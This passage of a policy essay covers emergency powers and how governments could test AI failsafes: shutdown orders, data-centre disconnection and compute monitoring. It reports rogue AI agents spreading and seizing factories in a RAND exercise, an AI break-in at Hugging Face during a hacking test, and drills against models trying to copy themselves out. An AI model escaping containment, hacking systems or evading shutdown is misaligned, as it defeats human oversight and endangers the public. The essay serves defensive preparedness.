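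The Congressional Research Service counted 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. Emergencies typically last nearly a decade. Most support sanctions, for example against terrorist groups or foreign officials accused of corruption. These policies are often defensible, but few respond to sudden events that leave Congress no time to pass a law.

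Presidents have also used the act to make up for laws that Congress let lapse. The statute behind US export controls expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared its expiry an emergency, and the controls rested on that declaration until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the US trade deficit, and used the act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The United States had run a trade deficit every year since 1976. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act does not authorise tariffs. By then the tariffs on Chinese goods had been in force for about a year. The court did not decide whether a 50-year-old deficit counts as an emergency, so a president can still declare an emergency on weak grounds and use the act's other powers.

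These emergencies last because ending them takes more effort than continuing them. Each one expires after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. Congress originally meant to be able to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. Under the British act, continuing takes more effort than ending, because the regulations lapse unless ministers make new ones and Parliament approves them.

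### What 137 countries did

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied many more cases of emergency powers. *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were in one at the same time.

They score each constitution on how easy it is to declare an emergency and how much power the government gains from one. How easy it is depends on who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it and what grounds the constitution accepts. The powers gained include dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press.

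In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when the constitution makes this easy. They find no such effect for political turmoil. Emergencies over turmoil are more likely when the country is also in an economic crisis. One reading is that a government will declare an emergency over a coup or riots even if the procedure is difficult, but may not do so over a flood.

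Abuse seems to depend more on how much power a government gains. Countries take longer to return to normal after an emergency when the constitution gives the executive greater emergency powers. In a study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that more people died, for a given number of people affected, where the constitution gave the government greater powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. Overall, the ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths.

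They conclude that governments use disasters as a pretext. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the correlation, because the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If the extra powers caused the deaths, the effect should be strongest where governments had activated them. Perhaps countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions also tend to handle disasters badly for other reasons, such as poor administration.

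Procedural safeguards can fail too. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them (13%) as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because governments skip a step they find burdensome, or because a longer procedure has more rules to break.

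### Why some officials acted quickly

People act sooner when they can see the harm, and millions watched the 11 September attacks on television. The Lion Air crash was also highly visible, but the FAA let the aircraft model fly for another four and a half months. In January 2013 the FAA had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, nine days after a battery fire in Boston and on the same day as a second battery failure in Japan, although nobody had died. A burnt battery points to a fault in the aircraft, whereas officials could attribute the Lion Air crash to its pilots. A visible cause may therefore matter more than visible harm. This is discouraging for AI, because investigators may need days to find out which system did the damage.

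The 787 case also supports an explanation based on cost, because airlines had only about 50 of those aircraft, six of them in the United States.

Being able to decide without anyone's approval helped Sliney. But WHO's director-general also had the final say in 2014 and 2020, and the head of the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time. One person with clear authority can act quickly but can also decide to wait, particularly when an expert committee is divided or the most worried staff can't reach that person.

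How easily a decision can be reversed should matter as well, because officials risk less with an order they can undo. Aircraft that have been ordered to land, for example, can take off again. But this explanation fits the British case badly. The regulations that ministers could have made in 2020 would have lapsed automatically within 30 days, and ministers preferred powers that lasted longer. Officials may also care less about whether they can lift an order than about the damage it does in the meantime. WHO could have withdrawn an Ebola declaration within weeks, but that would not have undone the losses to Guinea's trade.

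Practice is the most promising explanation, since the staff at the command centre stopped flights every day and only had to do it on a larger scale. WHO's response to Ebola fits this explanation less well, because its staff also knew the procedure. WHO had declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, within days of confirming that people in Mexico and the United States had the same new virus, and it declared another over polio on 5 May 2014, while Ebola was spreading. But its leaders had learned from the swine flu pandemic, which was milder than feared, that an early declaration could bring criticism. Practice may speed up a decision only if the people making it aren't punished for false alarms.

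Officials can also act too early. In 1976, after a new strain of influenza killed one American soldier, President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. About 45 million people got the vaccine before the government stopped the campaign that December. No pandemic came, and roughly 450 people developed a paralysing nerve disorder, many of them probably because of the vaccine.

Six cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. Four factors, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations, so at least ten are unobserved. Sliney had a visible threat, clear authority, an order he could undo and a practised staff, so his case can't show which of these he needed. Governments set up inquiries after disasters and rarely after a warning that came to nothing, so the selection is also biased towards delay and can't show how often officials act late in general. The cases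 do show that a legal power isn't enough to ensure timely action, since every official who acted late already had one.

### Opposite lessons for AI

In its guidance on AI crises, the London think tank Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements and emergency powers now, because decision-makers who have to negotiate from scratch will take too long. It observes that crises tend to activate existing arrangements and seldom produce new ones. The powers it recommends would start automatically under conditions defined in advance, and would include temporary restrictions on how an AI system operates and rapid access to company data.

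Their main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Diplomats had a full draft ready for years before governments were willing to agree to it. This is good evidence that a draft saves time once people want to act. It is weaker evidence that a draft helps persuade them to act, and persuading them was the main difficulty in the Ebola outbreak, in February 2020 and with the 737 MAX.

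Frazier instead warns against invoking emergency powers over AI before an emergency exists, and the record of the US economic powers act supports that concern. A president who can call a decades-old trade deficit an emergency could also call a competitor's progress in AI an emergency. If a shutdown power worked like that act, a president could keep an order against a company in force for years by issuing annual notices.

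The two lessons conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how a power starts and the other about how it ends. Chatham House itself calls for judicial limits and strict transparency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results, as far as they carry over from constitutions to a single industry, suggest that making a power easy to invoke is safer than making it very broad. For AI, that would favour a narrow order that one named official can issue on incomplete evidence, and that expires unless the legislature or a court, rather than the official, extends it.

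Such a power could still go unused, as the British one did. Giving the same officials a smaller version for routine use might prevent that. If a regulator regularly paused individual AI agents or restricted single features, its staff would know whom to call and what a pause would disrupt, much as the FAA's controllers knew how to stop traffic into one airport. California's motor vehicle department already has powers of this kind over driverless cars, but no American agency has them over general-purpose AI models. However, a regulator with everyday control over AI products would have more chances to misuse it, and companies would have good reason to demand quick appeals.

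## How can a failsafe be tested before it is needed?

Staff at the FAA's command centre were well practised on 11 September 2001 because they stopped flights every day. Nobody orders AI systems offline nearly that often, so officials would have to practise mostly through exercises. An exercise can also show whether a failsafe works, which a paperwork review can't. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) likewise argues that a completed assessment of federal networks doesn't establish that defences and response procedures will work together.

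### Four kinds of test

Suppose a government wants to test its procedure for ordering a developer to shut down a model. The cheapest way is a *discussion exercise*, often called a tabletop, in which officials read about an imaginary emergency and talk through what they would do. In an afternoon they might discover that two ministers each think the other is in charge, or that no law covers the case. But they only describe their actions, so an official can say they would call the company without knowing whom to call.

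In a *simulation with real communications*, participants stay at their own desks and contact one another by the means they would use in an emergency, such as phone or email. For example, someone might have to reach the developer's duty manager at 3 a.m. and get a reply to a mock order. The organisers learn how long messages take and where they get lost, but not whether the developer can stop the model, because the model keeps running throughout the exercise.

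The North American electricity industry holds a very large simulation of this kind, called GridEx, every two years. About 6,500 people from 450 organisations took part in November 2017. *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018), published by NERC, which sets the industry's reliability standards, describes two parts of the exercise, "distributed play", for which planners could adapt the scenario to local conditions, and a tabletop exercise for executives. Players don't operate equipment on the real grid, so GridEx can show whether hundreds of organisations can coordinate, but not whether their equipment would respond.

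In a *drill on real equipment*, the developer would shut something down, perhaps a copy of the model that serves 1% of its customers. This can expose technical mistakes, such as the forgotten model version that OpenAI found still running after its July shutdown. The main weakness is that everyone knows the date, so the best engineers will be on duty and somebody will have checked the passwords the day before.

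An *unannounced live test* gives people no chance to prepare, so it is the best way to find out whether anyone would notice an emergency. It is also the kind of test most likely to do damage, because people who don't know about it may react drastically. If they guess that it is a test, it no longer shows how they would behave when a mistake could kill people or end their own careers.

### Discussing a robot insurgency

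Most publicly described exercises on AI emergencies are discussions. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the federal government's first such exercise with industry in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident. The best documented exercise is RAND's "Robot Insurgency", which left many participants doubting whether anyone could respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread widely.

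Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

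In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants had to judge who was responsible, recommend a response and suggest how to prevent further attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

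The participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might want China to join a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Participants thought these options were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

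They also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help with defence, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. They gave more support to measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A failsafe that officials can use before they identify the attacker would avoid much of the delay.

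The exercise's timing was realistic. After a fictional week, participants learned who was responsible, and OpenAI took seven days to identify its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in ended. But the organisers then confirmed the answer, whereas real officials might get only a disputed intelligence assessment. Participants in all four runs also asked whether the United States could shut down particular robots and control systems without shutting down all of them, but answering that requires a drill rather than a discussion.

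European governments have since tried a less extreme scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safety constraints, and the government lost the leverage it had when dealing with a single developer.

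The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project, much as grounding the 737 MAX required the FAA to admit a mistake.

Other governments have held exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. In July 2026, US representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk,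 Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. None of these exercises involved stopping a real AI system.

AI companies are also rehearsing, though partly for a different purpose. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, and that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary guidance for developers from three US agencies, recommends drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill inside a company wouldn't show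 whether anyone outside could act.

### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

In November 2018, engineers on Plum Island, New York, tried to restart a blacked-out grid while attackers kept interfering with it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the week-long exercise to test new tools for utilities. The organisers could separate part of the government-owned island from the wider grid, so participants worked on live 13,200-volt lines without endangering anyone else's supply (Sobczak, 2018, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*).

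In the scenario, the power had been out for a month and the backup batteries at power plants and substations were empty. A large power station needs electricity to start, so the operators had to begin with a diesel generator and energise one substation after another, a process called a black start. Two fictional utilities each had to do this and then connect their systems. On the first day, one of them received a mock order from the energy secretary to keep a particular building powered whatever else happened, which rehearsed the emergency authority Congress had created in 2015. The organisers put inflatable, fan-driven figures on the building so everyone could see when the power failed.

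The utility with the order first restored power by hand. Its workers assumed they couldn't trust the computers, so they went out to flip the switches themselves, as Ukrainian crews had done in 2015. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) recounts that after six days of work, a cyberattack took out one of the two utilities. The operators had to route power to the building from the other utility, and succeeded by the end of the seventh day.

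That success is weak evidence, because the attackers were adjusting the difficulty. They had prepared about ten days' worth of attacks for the seven-day exercise and used harder ones whenever the defenders did well, so the operators were almost bound to reach their goal narrowly. The project's leader, Walter Weiss, wanted to find the limits of the tools, and the problems that came up were more informative than the result:

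- Researchers lost a whole day chasing a cyberattack that turned out to be an ordinary irregularity in the grid.
- Some tools worked but didn't present information in the form operators needed.
- Many tools needed their inventors to adjust them. The inventors were a ferry ride away, so each visit took an hour or two, and in a real blackout it could take days.
- Rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to show from the air where power was flowing.

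A tabletop would probably have missed most of these, since people planning around a table tend to assume that their tools will work.

The 2018 exercise was the fourth of seven, and the later ones let DARPA check whether it had fixed the problems. In the last exercise, in October 2020, staff from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). Responders still had no good way to examine an infected device, and a utility that lost its control software could still need weeks to rebuild its model of the grid by hand. The Energy Department later turned the exercise into a training programme for utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

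### Lessons that governments left unfinished

A test is of little use if nobody fixes what it finds. In October 2016, about 950 people from British national and local government, the health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. One weakness was that social care had no adequate plan for a surge in demand.

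Officials acted on some of the 22 detailed lessons. They drafted emergency legislation, and much of it went into the Coronavirus Act of 2020. Having the draft ready saved time when ministers needed the law. But from late 2018 the government moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Britain's Covid inquiry heard that by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the 22. Care homes entered the pandemic short of staff and protective equipment.

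Participants in Cygnus also did not rehearse lockdowns or mass contact tracing, because its planners assumed a flu virus that had already spread throughout the country. Even if officials had completed all 22 lessons, they would have been better prepared for flu than for Covid-19.

The American exercise came closer to the real event. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with other federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money, and too little capacity to make masks and ventilators quickly in the US. The White House later said it had responded with an order on flu vaccines that President Trump signed in September 2019. The other weaknesses remained five months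 after the draft. States competed for masks and ventilators, and the White House transferred leadership of the response from the health department to the disaster agency in the middle of the emergency.

Five months was too short to build factories but long enough to settle who was in charge, and Britain had more than three years. The Plum Island organisers had a budget and another exercise six months later, so someone would soon have to answer for any fault left unfixed. Officials who test AI failsafes could copy this by giving each fault to a named person with a deadline and then repeating the test. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends regular tabletop exercises and a way to review incidents afterwards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) goes a little further and suggests that the government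 update its plans to address limitations found in drills.

### Five tests with pass marks

A pass mark set before the test makes it harder to call a poor result a success. American nuclear power plants, for example, must be able to alert state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also increases its scrutiny of a plant if its staff get fewer than 90% of key decisions and notifications right and on time. Most of these are made in drills.

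The pass marks below are the author's illustrations. No regulator has adopted them, and people who have run these services would probably change the numbers.

| Failsafe | Test | Illustrative pass mark | Is there a precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | A government laboratory rents 10,000 chips through new companies and starts a harmless, undeclared training run | A responsible official knows the correct site within 72 hours, with no more than one false alarm that month | Partly: US investigators used a paper company to test licensing of radioactive materials |
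| Shutdown order | Officials receive a mock alert on an unannounced night and order a developer to stop one designated copy of a model | An authorised official signs within an hour, the copy stops within another hour, and an outside check finds no version still running | Partly: nuclear emergency drills test alerts and decisions, but not this kind of order |
| Data-centre disconnection | Engineers isolate a few cabinets running a harmless program that tries to copy a 1,000-gigabyte file elsewhere | Networks are off within 10 minutes of the order and power within 30, the copy is incomplete, and other customers notice nothing | Partly: Plum Island, and companies that take their own data centres out of service |
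| Hospital working without AI | Radiologists read a day's scans unaided while AI checks them in the background | Doctors read every urgent scan within the usual time limit and find at least 95% of the urgent problems that doctors and AI find together | Not for AI, but hospitals rehearse losing their computers |
| Insurers' reserves | A regulator has insurers calculate their losses if 40% of customers with AI cover claim in full on the same day | Each insurer can pay all valid claims and still meet its legal minimum for capital | Yes: regulators already test insurers against large cyber losses |

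Some of these time limits come from earlier examples. The training run would last three days, so an alert after 72 hours would be too late to stop it. The ten-minute limit for the networks is slightly shorter than the roughly 13 minutes the file would take to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection. But timing starts when the order is given, so a site could pass the test and still respond too late in an emergency that nobody noticed for an hour. The 30 minutes for cutting power would also have to include cutting the backup supply.

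Past exercises have each tested only part of what disconnecting an AI system would involve. Participants in an exercise on Plum Island worked with real power lines under attack, but they were trying to keep the power on. In 2014, Facebook began taking whole data centres out of service to check that its other sites could carry the load. Those drills show that a company can lose a site without interrupting its service, but they didn't involve a system that was trying to escape.

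The insurance test is the easiest to run because it happens mainly on paper. The Bank of England included several cyberattack scenarios in its 2022 stress test of large insurers, so a regulator would mostly need to write a new scenario. The hospital test needs more care. If the AI finds an urgent problem that the radiologist missed, somebody has to tell the patient's doctor immediately, even though this makes the test slightly less realistic.

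A single successful drill proves little about reliability. Even if officials stop the designated copy in ten drills out of ten, the procedure could still fail up to about 26% of the time, because a procedure with that failure rate would pass ten drills in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. These figures hold only if the drills are independent and each resembles a real emergency.

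Disconnecting a data centre 299 times for a statistical test is impractical, but a developer could stop a small test copy every night, and a regulator could send a mock alert every week. It would make sense to test the easy steps often and the whole sequence once or twice a year, because the full test shows whether the steps work together.

### What can go wrong with a test

Testing a safety system can cause the disaster the system is meant to prevent. At Chernobyl in April 1986, a reactor exploded while operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Drills can also be dangerous if staff mistake them for real emergencies. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an unannounced drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state, which took 38 minutes to correct.

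These are good reasons to start with small tests on isolated equipment. Organisers of a live test should agree in advance when to stop it, and a few people on every shift should know about it and have the authority to end it. A hospital could postpone its test if an unusual number of emergency patients arrived. Some risk would remain, but a hospital that can't safely turn off its AI for a day in good conditions needs a better fallback.

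Publishing results creates a different risk. If a report identified a data centre that took four hours to disconnect, an attacker would know where to go. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing only the date, the type of test and the share of sites that passed, and giving the details to the operators and an oversight body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly reports to Congress each year on mock attacks on power plants without publishing individual weaknesses. Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so before the pandemic few outsiders could ask why the work was unfinished.

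Cooperative participants also make a test too easy. Utilities volunteered for the Plum Island exercise, and a developer that agreed to a shutdown drill would presumably want to pass it. Organisers could have a lawyer play a company that refuses the shutdown order and demands to see the evidence for it. They could also tell the duty engineer not to answer the phone, or bar officials from using the developer's monitoring. At least one version should require the cloud provider to stop the model without the developer's help.

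An opponent that adapts is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. BloombergQuint's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* explains that hackers who stay in the system and keep disrupting a restart could stretch a blackout from hours to weeks. An official at the grid operator PJM compares restoring power under these conditions to repairing hurricane damage while the hurricane is still overhead. The attackers on Plum Island did adapt, but they were also trying to keep the exercise going for the full week, which gave them a reason to hold back that a real opponent would not have.

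Organisers can make a test more realistic by using AI models as attackers. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where it could not harm critical systems if it strayed from its task. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began during a test of hacking ability. Such tests are therefore safer on an isolated copy of a network than at a working power company.

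Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the system in a drill is less capable than the one the failsafe is meant to stop. This limits what a pass proves, but a failure is still informative, because there is no reason to expect a data centre that can't contain today's models to contain stronger ones. A certificate should therefore record which model played the attacker and expire when a much more capable one appears. GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never breached, so a defence that had passed a test against Sol might have needed retesting within months.
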